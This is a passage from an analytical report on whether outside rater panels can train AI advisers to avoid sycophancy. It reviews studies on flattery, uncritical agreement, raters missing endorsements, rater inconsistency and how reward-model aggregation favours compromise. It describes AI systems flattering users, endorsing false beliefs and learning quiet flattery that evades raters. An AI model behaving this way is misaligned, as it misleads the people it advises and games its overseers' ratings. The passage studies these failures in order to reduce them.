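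Outsiders may also think better about the decision itself. Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross tested this in three experiments with 693 people, published in *Psychological Science* in 2014. Participants thought about a conflict in a close relationship, such as a partner's infidelity, either as their own problem or as someone else's. They reasoned more wisely about someone else's problem, meaning they were more willing to admit the limits of their knowledge, consider other points of view, and look for compromise. The difference was about as large among people aged 60 to 80 as among those aged 20 to 40.

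The prime minister's early election resembles these conflicts in one way, since her own standing is at stake and a panellist's isn't. But the experiments measured how people reasoned and didn't establish that their conclusions were right. A panellist would also need to know how polls move during a campaign, which isn't needed to reason wisely about a friend's marriage.

Grossmann and Kross also found that the difference disappeared when people thought about their own problem as an outside observer would. This result helps explain why outsiders do better, but it also suggests a simpler remedy, which is to have the prime minister rate the advice as if another country's leader had asked for it. She might do this in an experiment but forget to when she is busy, whereas outsiders already have that distance.

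Outside raters can lose their detachment if they are instructed to imagine being the principal, as participants did in Cheng and colleagues' hypothetical disputes.

### Reading other people's chats with AI

The most relevant evidence comes from people who read conversations between a chatbot and somebody else. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) used such readers to develop a questionnaire that measures sycophancy when no answer is clearly correct. After a preliminary study, they ran two more with 291 and 295 people recruited online. Each participant read one conversation about a moral or personal question, in which the chatbot was instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge the user's views.

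The final questionnaire has eight items in three groups, and each item is scored from 1 to 5. Uncritical agreement covers whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, disagreed with any of it, and questioned the user's assumptions. Obsequiousness covers excessive flattery, eagerness to please, and trying to get into the user's good graces. Excitement covers enthusiasm for the conversation. The table shows how each kind of sycophancy correlated with participants' other ratings of the chatbot. The first number in each cell comes from the study with 291 people and the second from the one with 295.

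| Readers' rating of the chatbot | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.26, −0.34 | 0.24, 0.25 |
| Quality of information | −0.08, 0.00 | −0.27, −0.33 | 0.26, 0.26 |
| Usefulness and value | 0.00, −0.07 | −0.22, −0.32 | 0.30, 0.25 |
| Intention to use it | 0.01, 0.07 | −0.18, −0.23 | 0.29, 0.32 |
| Empathy | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.09, −0.06 | 0.45, 0.45 |

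Readers trusted chatbots less when they found them obsequious, and thought less of their information, but they liked enthusiastic chatbots. Uncritical agreement made almost no difference to trust or to the perceived quality of information, although readers did find agreeable chatbots more empathetic. None of these relationships is strong. The largest correlation between obsequiousness and trust, −0.34, accounts for about 12% of the variation in trust.

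The near-zero correlations between agreement and trust may understate how much agreement sways readers. Chatbots that agreed a lot also tended to be obsequious (correlations of 0.61 and 0.49), so readers' distrust of obsequiousness would have lowered their trust in the agreeable chatbots. We can remove that influence with a standard formula for partial correlation. Among chatbots rated as equally obsequious, readers put slightly more trust in the ones that agreed more (correlations of about 0.19 and 0.23). This is a rough calculation from published averages, and it can't show that agreement caused the trust. But it suggests that an adviser could keep agreeing with the principal, drop the fawning, and gain the panel's trust.

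Neutrality towards agreement isn't necessarily a failing, because the questionnaire asks whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, and that viewpoint is sometimes right. Ideally, readers would reward agreement with sound views and penalise agreement with unsound ones, which could average out to zero. The average could also be zero if readers ignored whether the user was right. The correlations fit both explanations, but a panel would be nearly useless if the second were true and valuable if the first were.

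Rehani and colleagues' participants all rated other people's conversations, and the researchers caution that the questionnaire might behave differently when people rate their own. They suggest that recipients may notice sycophancy less than outsiders do, because people who think their own view makes sense will see agreement as appropriate. The studies show how outsiders react to sycophancy, but not whether they resist it better than the chatbot's actual users, who were not among the raters. Each participant also rated only one conversation, whereas a panel that trains an adviser usually compares two answers to the same question, which might make flattery easier to notice.

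### Blatant and quiet flattery

An AI could advise a prime minister to call an early election in three ways. The first version praises her courage and political genius. A panel would probably mark it down, given how readers in Rehani and colleagues' studies responded to obsequiousness. The second is upbeat and eager about the campaign, and a panel might well mark it up. The third is a calm memo that accepts her assumption about the polls and gives four good reasons to go early. Every sentence in it may be true, but Du and colleagues note that flattery often works by leaving out faults, and a panellist who knows little about elections would not see what was missing.

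Training could then remove blatant flattery while increasing the subtler kind. Suppose an adviser starts out agreeing with the prime minister's mistake half the time, using ten different answers equally often, and correcting it with one standard answer the rest of the time. Raters narrowly prefer nine of the agreeing answers to the correction, by 55% to 45%, but 99% prefer the correction to the tenth, which gushes. B is then about −0.28, because the raters' strong dislike of the gushing answer outweighs their slight preference for the other nine. Very light training reduces agreement slightly. But with the optimisation pressure β at 10, the adviser agrees with her mistake 87% of the time and almost never gushes. Anyone who checked only for obvious flattery would think that the panel had worked.

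Rehani and colleagues' data also suggest a better use of outsiders. Their readers could tell when a chatbot was agreeing uncritically, but didn't think less of the chatbot for it. In the study with 291 people, they rated the flattering chatbots an average of 4.46 out of 5 for uncritical agreement and the challenging ones 2.70. The two sets of instructions differed unusually sharply, and lay raters may overlook milder endorsement. Still, a developer could ask panellists to report whether an answer questions the principal's assumptions, separately from which answer they prefer, and use those reports to apply the kind of penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose. An elections expert would still have to say which of her assumptions deserved questioning.

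## Do raters themselves prefer agreeable answers?

Panel raters have no stake in the principal's plans, but they still have preferences, and training passes those on to the adviser. If raters generally prefer supportive answers, the second source of bias that Shapira and colleagues suggest, replacing the principal with outsiders won't remove that bias. The evidence for this preference is weaker than people often assume. There is better evidence that raters overlook agreement, which means they can't mark it down.

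### What rating data reward

Much of the belief that human ratings reward sycophancy goes back to work at Anthropic by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. (This is a separate paper from the 2026 study of Claude conversations.) They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted this formula to the crowdworkers' choices:

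P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. The weight αᵢ measures how much that feature influences raters. The model is the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap between the two scores split into 23 parts, so it estimates how much agreeing with the user helps an answer when everything else is equal.

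Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, although an authoritative tone sometimes predicted it better. The effects were small, with no single feature changing an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, so an answer that agreed with a mistaken user would tend to gain from matching the user's beliefs but lose from being untrue.

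This result is weaker evidence about panels than it seems, because much of the dataset has author-coupled ratings, made by the people who had held the conversations. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes the task a little differently, as choosing the more helpful answer as if one had written the request. On either description, the raters judged the answers from the user's position rather than as advice to somebody else, though they probably cared less about the answers than a prime minister would.

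Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta also reanalysed this dataset alongside two others. One came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two AI models and vote for the better answer. In the other, Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers to each question. An AI grader placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation and judged whether the user's claim was valid.

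The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | Anthropic's dataset | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

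The preference for agreement is weak overall, and in all three datasets the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference is also justified, because raters favoured agreement with users who had their facts right. The worrying figure is the +23.4 for Chatbot Arena, where people voted on answers to their own questions and favoured validation most when their moral claims were invalid. This fits the case against principal approval. But the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so we can't tell from the table whether voting on answers to their own questions made the difference. Some categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, and the −2.3 could easily be chance.

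Even raters who reward agreement only when it is deserved could produce a sycophantic adviser. If users in the data are usually right, the reward model may learn to score agreement highly even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking how often users are right in each part of the data and rebalancing it before training.

They also found that the preference for validating answers was stronger when the user seemed closed to disagreement. If panels react similarly, a prime minister who writes "I've decided to call an early election, so how do I win?" will get more agreeable advice than one who asks what she might be missing.

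### Convincing falsehoods

Sharma and colleagues ran a second experiment that did use outsiders. They collected 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, five crowdworkers saw a message from a user who held the belief and compared two answers, one that corrected it with an explanation and one that endorsed it. This gave 1,330 comparisons. None of the crowdworkers was the user who held the belief, and the researchers told them not to check facts elsewhere.

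The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder to recognise as false. The paper's best-known figures, 95% and 45%, describe a reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, which had itself been trained partly on human comparisons and partly on AI ones. It preferred the sycophantic answer to a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. The 95% figure may reflect the missing explanation as much as a preference for agreement, since a bare denial gives no reason to believe it.

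The sycophantic answers were also unusually persuasive. The researchers instructed a model to write subtly deceptive paragraphs, then used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. That makes the experiment a reasonable test of how raters would cope with a very capable adviser, and a poor guide to how often they fall for ordinary answers. (The researchers also admit that a few of the "misconceptions" may be true.)

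A crowdworker who chose the false answer may simply have believed it. The same answer might have fooled them just as well if the user had asked a neutral question. Researchers could test this by showing raters the same two answers after a neutral question and after one that states the user's belief, but this experiment didn't. It therefore shows that outsiders can be misled, but not that they prefer answers that agree with the user.

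The two problems need different remedies. Suppose a panel rewards a polished but false account of how poll leads hold up during campaigns. More time, reference material and a pollster on the panel should help if the members were fooled, but would do little if they knew the account was false and chose it because it was encouraging.

### Endorsement that raters miss

When an adviser agrees with a false factual claim, raters can at least check it. But advisers often agree by accepting someone's account of events, which is harder to check. For example, a prime minister might suspect that her finance minister opposes an early election out of personal ambition, and the adviser's answer might treat that as fact.

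Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied this kind of agreement in emotional support. They had GPT-5.6 answer nearly 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. They sorted what the answers did into three groups: soothing (comfort and reassurance), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing. Endorsing covers agreeing with the person's moral judgements, stating guesses about other people's motives as fact ("They clearly don't respect you"), and raising the emotional intensity.

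Two AI judges scored 8,930 answers. Compared with the default version, the friend and therapist versions both soothed more. The friend version also endorsed more, by 0.21 standard deviations, and reframed slightly less, while the therapist version endorsed less and reframed more.

The researchers then tested whether lay raters could see these differences. They recruited 94 US adults, and each read one post and its three answers. Each of the 90 answers had about three raters. Two clinically trained raters independently coded 60 of the answers for the same behaviours.

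| Group of behaviours | Reliability of a single lay rater | Agreement between the two experts | Expert-confirmed cases that lay majorities caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.29 | 0.80 | 86% |
| Reframing | 0.27 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Endorsing | 0.08 | 0.40 | 60% |

The first column gives the estimated share of variation in individual ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. For endorsing, that share is about 8%, and the rest comes from differences between raters and from noise. In the second column, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

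The 60% is 18 of 30 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Each case is a single behaviour, and one answer could supply up to three, so the 30 cases may come from fewer than 30 answers. Both experts had marked all 30, which suggests that they were among the clearer cases. When both experts had marked a case as free of endorsement, lay majorities agreed 86% of the time.

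The experts are a shaky standard here too, because their agreement of 0.40 on endorsing has a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.64. When Chi and colleagues averaged the lay ratings and compared them with the experts' average, agreement was 0.41, about the same as between the two experts. Averaging removes some noise, so this comparison favors the lay raters, but their ratings clearly contained some signal.

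Lay raters also found the three versions about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, the friend averaged 2.87, the therapist 2.78 and the default version 2.73. The raters were paying some attention, since they identified which persona had written an answer 48% of the time, against 33% by chance. They noticed an answer's style but didn't rate it differently for what it endorsed. Readers in the Social Sycophancy Scale studies were similarly indifferent to uncritical agreement.

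The equal ratings may have an innocent explanation. The personas differed only modestly in endorsement, so raters had little to react to, and endorsement was sometimes right because some of these people had been badly treated. Chi and colleagues assessed the answers themselves but did not measure what happened to anyone who followed them.

Even so, the raters' indifference is a poor safeguard. The test of equal helpfulness only ruled out a difference of more than half a point between friend and therapist. That is a loose standard for training, because strong optimisation can magnify a preference too small for a study of this size to detect.

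### Does expertise cure the problem?

In the table above, the two clinically trained raters agreed with each other far more than lay raters did. This suggests training helps people recognise endorsement, but Chi and colleagues did not ask the trained raters which answers they preferred.

In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked experts for something close to a preference. They took 90 mental health questions from a public forum where licensed therapists reply, and paired a therapist's answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Then 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists rated the answers without being told that AI had written any of them. They rated whether each answer was clear, supportive, respectful and nonjudgmental, whether it answered the question, and whether they liked it overall. The therapists also rated whether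 it was professionally acceptable.

Both groups rated the AI answers higher on every question. The statistical evidence for this preference was very strong among the public but less certain among the therapists, because there were so few of them. All 18 of the therapists' comparisons favoured AI at the usual standard of significance, but only three passed a stricter standard that accounts for running many tests.

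The therapists may have preferred the AI answers for good reasons rather than because of flattery. The human answers came from therapists writing on a public forum, who were not treating a patient and may have hurried some of their answers. The AI answers were longer, and may well have covered more of what the person asked. Wang and colleagues did not measure sycophancy or test which answers would have helped people more. Although participants liked the AI answers, about three quarters of the public said they would rather seek help from a human therapist, and 70% of the therapists were extremely unlikely to recommend AI for the kind of advice given in therapy.

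The questions themselves may have favoured agreeable answers. An answer that tells someone they are partly to blame for a quarrel is unlikely to score well for "not judging", even with an expert rater. If Wang and colleagues had asked whether each answer accepted an unproven account of the quarrel, the same therapists might have rated the answers quite differently.

A panel of political scientists could have the same difficulty. They know that poll leads can vanish and would probably catch a claim to the contrary. But if they can rate only how clear, constructive and respectful the advice is, they have nowhere to record what they know, and their expertise helps less.

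### Raters who merge two questions

Asking raters separate questions doesn't guarantee separate answers. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, tested eight versions of Google's Gemini on 350 prompts designed to draw out flattery or improper compliance. An AI judge scored 8,830 responses, and five people scored 73 of them, with one mark for sycophancy and another for whether the model had refused the request. The people tended to score responses that complied as sycophantic and refusals as not sycophantic, with a correlation of 0.71 between the two marks. For the AI judge, the correlation on the same 73 responses was 0.07.

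The raters did not always treat a refusal as proof of candour, since a response can refuse a request and still flatter the user. One user wanted to claim 90% of a house as a home office for tax purposes and asked the model to support the protest. Gemini replied that it could "absolutely validate the spirit of your protest" before declining to back the claim. This response got the top human score for sycophancy.

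Keough's human panel is weak evidence. Keough was one of the five raters, and three of the others were relatives. The 73 responses they rated were those on which the AI judge's ratings had wavered. The raters agreed poorly about how sycophantic a response was, averaging 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some prompts demanded praise outright, so complying with them required flattery.

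The AI judge is not a neutral standard either, because its sycophancy scores varied less than the human ones on these responses, which would tend to lower its correlation. Three other AI judges, scoring a larger sample, had correlations between 0.23 and 0.41. All of these are well below the human figure, but only an independent panel could show whether people in general merge the two judgements.

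If raters prefer agreeable answers, a panel rating political advice might take opposition to a leader's plan as a sign of honesty. Suppose a prime minister plans an early election, and the adviser tells her that a leader with her rare instincts will see that waiting is the bolder choice. That answer opposes her plan but still flatters her. Another answer might support the early election on good evidence, without praising her, and be marked down as sycophantic.

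### Asking about named behaviours

Raters answering a question such as "which answer is better?" must each decide how to weigh clarity, warmth, accuracy and frankness, but their ratings show only the final choice. Suppose one answer is clearer but accepts a shaky assumption. A rater might prefer it because they noticed the assumption and decided that clarity mattered more, or because they never noticed the assumption. The reward model receives the same comparison in both cases.

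When raters are asked about a specific behaviour, such as stating a guess about someone's motives as fact, they report whether it occurs and the developer decides how heavily to penalise it. Chi and colleagues' form asks first whether the behaviour is present, then how strong it is on a scale from 1 to 4, with an example for each level. A developer can then distinguish raters who missed an endorsement, and need better training, from those who saw it but thought it mild, and may need a clearer scale.

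Raters can miss the behaviour even when it is named for them. Chi and colleagues' lay raters had the form in front of them, but their majorities flagged only 60% of the 30 endorsements that both experts had marked. They also wrongly flagged 14% of the cases that both experts had marked as free of endorsement. A rough calculation shows that such imperfect flags can still be useful. If a developer takes one point off the reward for each flag, answers with an endorsement lose 0.60 points on average and answers without one lose 0.14, a difference of 0.46. If raters otherwise prefer the endorsing answer 60% of the time, that answer has a lead of 0.41 points. A penalty of about 0.9 points per flag would cancel that lead on average.

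This works only if the misses are roughly random. If raters consistently miss the same subtle kind of endorsement, it will go unpenalised and training will favour it.

A list of behaviours also covers only what somebody thought to put on it. Chi and colleagues' form has no entry for leaving out an important risk, so it would record no fault in an answer that never mentions that the prime minister's lead could vanish. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader does have a separate category for omission. Raters giving an overall score can respond to a fault that nobody has named yet, as OpenAI's testers did when they felt that GPT-4o was slightly off, so a panel has good reason to collect both overall scores and behaviour ratings.

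## What should be done when the panel disagrees?

Suppose nine panellists read blunt advice telling the prime minister not to call an early election. Five think it excellent and four think it poor. A developer could average their scores, take a vote or discard the item. Any of these could be reasonable or harmful, depending on why the panellists disagree.

### Four reasons for disagreement

Some raters may be wrong. One of the four might believe that a poll lead never shrinks during a campaign, which a pollster could quickly correct. Others may have no settled view and would score the same advice differently if they saw it again next week.

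The raters may also hold different values. If one thinks a government ought to serve its full term and another thinks a leader should take any lawful chance of a bigger majority, no fact about polling will resolve their disagreement. Or they may be making different guesses about the prime minister's situation. A rater who assumes her coalition is solid might agree with one who assumes it is about to collapse if both were told which was true.

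The remedy depends on why the raters disagree. Evidence corrects errors, and information about the prime minister replaces guesses about him or her. Averaging more ratings works well for unstable judgements, and for errors if they are scattered in both directions. Averaging does not settle a conflict of values, although the resulting number can make the conflict look settled.

Comparisons alone don't show which cause produced the disagreement. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information "hidden context". The term covers anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's values, mood or guesses about the prime minister.

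A developer can learn something about why raters disagree by showing them a few items twice and asking for a sentence of explanation. Raters who disagree could also read each other's reasons and rate again. If one of them changes their mind because of a fact, the disagreement probably came from an error or a guess. If both understand the other's reasons and neither changes their rating, it probably came from a difference in values.

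Raters may also understand the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Each will apply their own meaning consistently, so repeating items won't expose the problem, but asking for reasons might.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Unstable judgement is more common than most training methods assume. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for it in two public datasets where people gave scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people from many countries rated chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests are. The researchers found pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called the ratings inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

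In PRISM, the typical rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. Only 20% of all 683 pairs were rated inconsistently, which suggests that some raters with many pairs were much more consistent than the typical rater. In PluriHarms, the typical rater was inconsistent on 37% of pairs, but this figure is harder to interpret because some paired requests differed in ways that justified different scores. For three pairs that meant the same thing in different words, 71% of the repeat ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

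The researchers also classified 44 cases from PRISM in which somebody gave inconsistent scores to exactly the same exchange. They judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real preference to report. One person had scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14, they thought the rater had constructed a preference on the spot. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. (These 44 cases were all inconsistent to begin with, so they show what inconsistency looks like and not how common it is.)

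Advice about election timing probably belongs with the second group. Most people have never had to think about it, and a panellist might notice the adviser's candour one day and its gloominess another. Panellists may be more consistent when choosing between two answers than when scoring each out of 100, but this research didn't test that.

Dropping the inconsistent raters is risky because it can change the panel's verdict without improving it. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored requests as more harmful by 13 points on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. But the consistent raters may not be the better judges. Somebody who gives almost every request 100 will be very consistent and very severe, which could explain part of the pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters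 by consistency produces a better reward model.

The study also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. A developer therefore can't use a questionnaire to recruit panellists who rate consistently, and would have to identify them by repeating items during the rating work.

### How many raters are enough?

If the trouble is noise, more raters will help, and we can calculate how many. Suppose a share r of the variation in one rater's scores comes from differences between the answers that raters in general recognise, and the rest, 1 − r, is noise. Averaging k raters leaves the first part unchanged and divides the noise by k. The reliability of the average is then r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which people usually write as the Spearman-Brown formula:

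R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In Chi and colleagues' study of emotional support, the reliability of a single lay rater (r) was 0.29 for soothing and 0.08 for endorsing. To reach a reliability of 0.80, a common target, a panel would need about 10 raters to judge soothing and about 46 to judge endorsing. A panel of three would reach only 0.21 for endorsing.

Forty-six raters per answer would be very expensive, but training may not require that many. A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so the noise in one rating can cancel against the noise in others on similar questions. A developer with a fixed budget might do better with many answers rated once than with a few rated 46 times. The calculation matters more when the panel has to judge one particular piece of advice, or when the developer wants to know which answers people really disagree about, since one rating per answer can't show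 disagreement.

### Reliable panels can be wrong

Reliability means that another panel of the same kind would give similar scores, not that the scores are right. If all the raters find reassurance attractive, their ratings could be highly reliable and still favour the adviser that reassures.

Majority votes have the same limitation. Suppose eleven raters each have a 60% chance of picking the better of two answers, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 75% of the time. But if a shared misconception lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time. The panel then does worse than any one of its members, and adding more raters like them lowers its accuracy further.

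Raters' mistakes are also rarely independent. They read the same newspapers and follow the same instructions. If n raters have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, their average is about as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. With eleven raters and a correlation of 0.3, that is 11 / 4, or 2.75. Three independent raters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 65% of the time, so most of the gain from having eleven has gone. No amount of recruitment will restore it, because at this correlation even an infinitely large panel is worth only 3.3 independent raters. Adding a few people who are likely to make different mistakes would help more than adding dozens like those already there.

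Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions might be one source of shared error. Raters who spend long periods reading distressing material could come to prefer different answers, perhaps including more emotionally validating ones. If many raters shift in the same direction, averaging their ratings won't remove the error, even if each works alone. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but present no data showing that the shift happens. They do identify a weakness in the usual quality checks, which look for raters who disagree with their colleagues and so would miss a shift that everyone shares.

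### Experts disagree too

A panel of specialists should make fewer errors, but the best-documented expert panels still disagree a good deal. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well AI systems answer health questions, has 5,000 conversations and drew on 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Physicians wrote criteria for good answers and, for part of the project, judged whether particular answers met them.

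*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of those judgements, covering 29,511 cases. Physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They said the criterion was met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would split on about 35%. Corrected for chance, agreement was roughly 0.36 out of 1, which is modest for trained people answering a yes-or-no question about a written criterion.

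Unusually harsh physicians accounted for little of the disagreement. Differences in overall leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and removing seven outliers' votes lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Missing or ambiguous information more than doubled the odds of a split, but physicians did not disagree more where the medicine itself was uncertain.

Some of the disagreement may arise because individual physicians would judge the same case differently on another occasion. No physician judged a case twice, so the data can't separate this inconsistency from real disagreement between colleagues. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

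OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress by writing model answers, rating responses and advising on policy. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses in serious situations and found 39–52% fewer undesirable ones from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71–77% of the time.

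That is close to the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors, most of whom had no comparable training. The comparison is unfair to the clinicians, because OpenAI had chosen difficult conversations for them and the tasks were different. Still, hiring experts clearly doesn't eliminate disagreement.

The clinicians' verdict on the two models can still be sound, because noise in single judgements largely averages out over hundreds of responses. Their judgement of any one response would be much less reliable. This suggests that an expert panel is better suited to choosing between versions of an adviser than to certifying one piece of advice before the prime minister reads it.

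### What experts mean by sycophancy

Members of a panel that guards against flattery may also disagree about what flattery is. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 106 researchers who had published on sycophancy or related subjects. About 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. The respondents also rated 24 descriptions of AI behaviour on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic).

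A single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.184, while the average of all 106 experts' ratings had a reliability of 0.960, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. Averaging about 18 experts would give 0.80. A second survey of similar researchers would therefore rank the behaviours in much the same order, but one researcher's ratings predict that order poorly.

The experts broadly agreed that favouring the user's opinions is sycophantic, whether the system does it openly (an average of 1.13) or by selecting evidence and leaving out alternatives (1.20). Open praise and validation of the user as a person averaged 1.15. Subtler treatment of the person, such as deferential language or softened feedback, averaged 0.14, close to neutral.

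Experts might therefore disagree about whether an adviser is sycophantic if it softens bad news to spare the prime minister's feelings. The 0.960 doesn't show who is right, because they disagree about what counts as sycophancy, and averaging their definitions produces a compromise that few of them may hold. The developer should decide beforehand whether softened bad news counts, and tell the raters. Otherwise some of the panel's disagreement about the adviser will actually be about the definition of sycophancy.

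### Mean, majority or minimum?

Some disagreement will remain after the developer has corrected errors and supplied missing facts, so the developer needs a rule for turning the panel's scores into a reward. Suppose the nine panellists score two answers out of 10, one blunt and one hedged. Five give the blunt answer 9 and four give it 2, while all nine give the hedged answer 6.

| Rule | Blunt advice | Hedged advice | Winner |
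|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 5.9 | 6 | Hedged |
| Majority preference | 5 raters | 4 raters | Blunt |
| Lowest score | 2 | 6 | Hedged |

Taking the mean reflects how strongly raters feel, but it assumes that one rater's 9 means the same as another's. The result here is also fragile, because the two answers would have tied if one of the five had given the blunt advice 10 instead of 9. The majority rule doesn't need that assumption, but its result would be the same even if the four had thought the blunt advice disastrous.

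Using the lowest score as the panel's result gives every rater a veto. That is sensible if a low score signals danger. If one panellist is a constitutional lawyer who gives the advice a 2 because following it would break the law, the other eight scores shouldn't outweigh hers. But as a general rule it favours advice that no rater objects to, which may be useless to a prime minister who has to choose.

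The developer can also report the split. The prime minister would learn that five panellists found the blunt advice excellent and four found it poor, along with their reasons. A score of 5.9 doesn't show this, since it could also mean that every rater found the advice mediocre. Reporting works well for a single important decision, but the developer still needs a rule because training requires a reward for each answer.

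### Why pooled comparisons favour compromise

Most developers pool all the raters' comparisons and fit a reward model to them, without deliberately choosing a rule for handling disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, such a model ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule in which an answer's score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

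Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the Bradley-Terry scores fit as well as they can, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one:

Borda(y) = the average, over alternatives z, of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_y − r_z)))

The right-hand side increases with r_y, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score, so real systems only approximate this result.

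The Borda count agrees with the majority when there are two answers, so the blunt advice wins, but it may not agree when there are three. Suppose the panel also sees a flattering answer, which all nine raters score 4. The five who like bluntness rank the answers blunt, hedged, flattering. The other four rank them hedged, flattering, blunt. The blunt answer beats each of the others by five votes to four, for an average win rate of 56%. The hedged answer loses to the blunt one but beats the flattering one by nine votes to none, so its average is 72% and it gets the highest reward.

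Solving for the scores gives the hedged answer a lead of about 0.5 over the blunt one. The reward model would therefore predict that 62% of raters prefer the hedge, when only 44% do. If the same nine raters, with the same opinions, had never seen the flattering answer, the blunt one would have led by ln(5/4), or 0.22. Optimisation pressure magnifies these leads. Suppose the adviser starts out equally likely to give each answer, and β is 10. The adviser ends up giving the hedged answer about 150 times as often as the blunt one if the comparisons include the flattering answer. If they don't, it gives the blunt answer about nine times as often as the hedged one.

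The adviser usually generates the answers that raters compare, so its habits can affect the outcome. Halpern and colleagues warn that adding near-duplicates of one answer can change the rewards of others. If the adviser tends to produce many versions of the same flattering answer, the hedged answer gets more comparisons it can easily win.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues explain that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. The blunt answer wins both of its contests, so it would come first. A seemingly routine data-cleaning step can therefore decide whether the prime minister gets blunt advice or a compromise.

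A compromise that everybody finds acceptable is a reasonable choice if the four raters have spotted a real danger in the blunt advice, but a poor one if they have misunderstood the polls.

### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons record which answer a rater prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. A minority need the information badly. Each comparison counts the same, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less, even though mentioning them would do more good overall. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many are collected.

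Collecting scores as well as comparisons would capture some of this intensity, although Ghafouri and colleagues' results suggest that the scores will be noisy.

The Borda count also rewards tactical voting. In the three-answer example, a rater who wants the blunt answer to win could rank the hedged answer last, below the flattering answer they like less. If four of the five did so, the blunt answer would come first. One rater acting alone would fail, so keeping panellists apart while they rate offers some protection.

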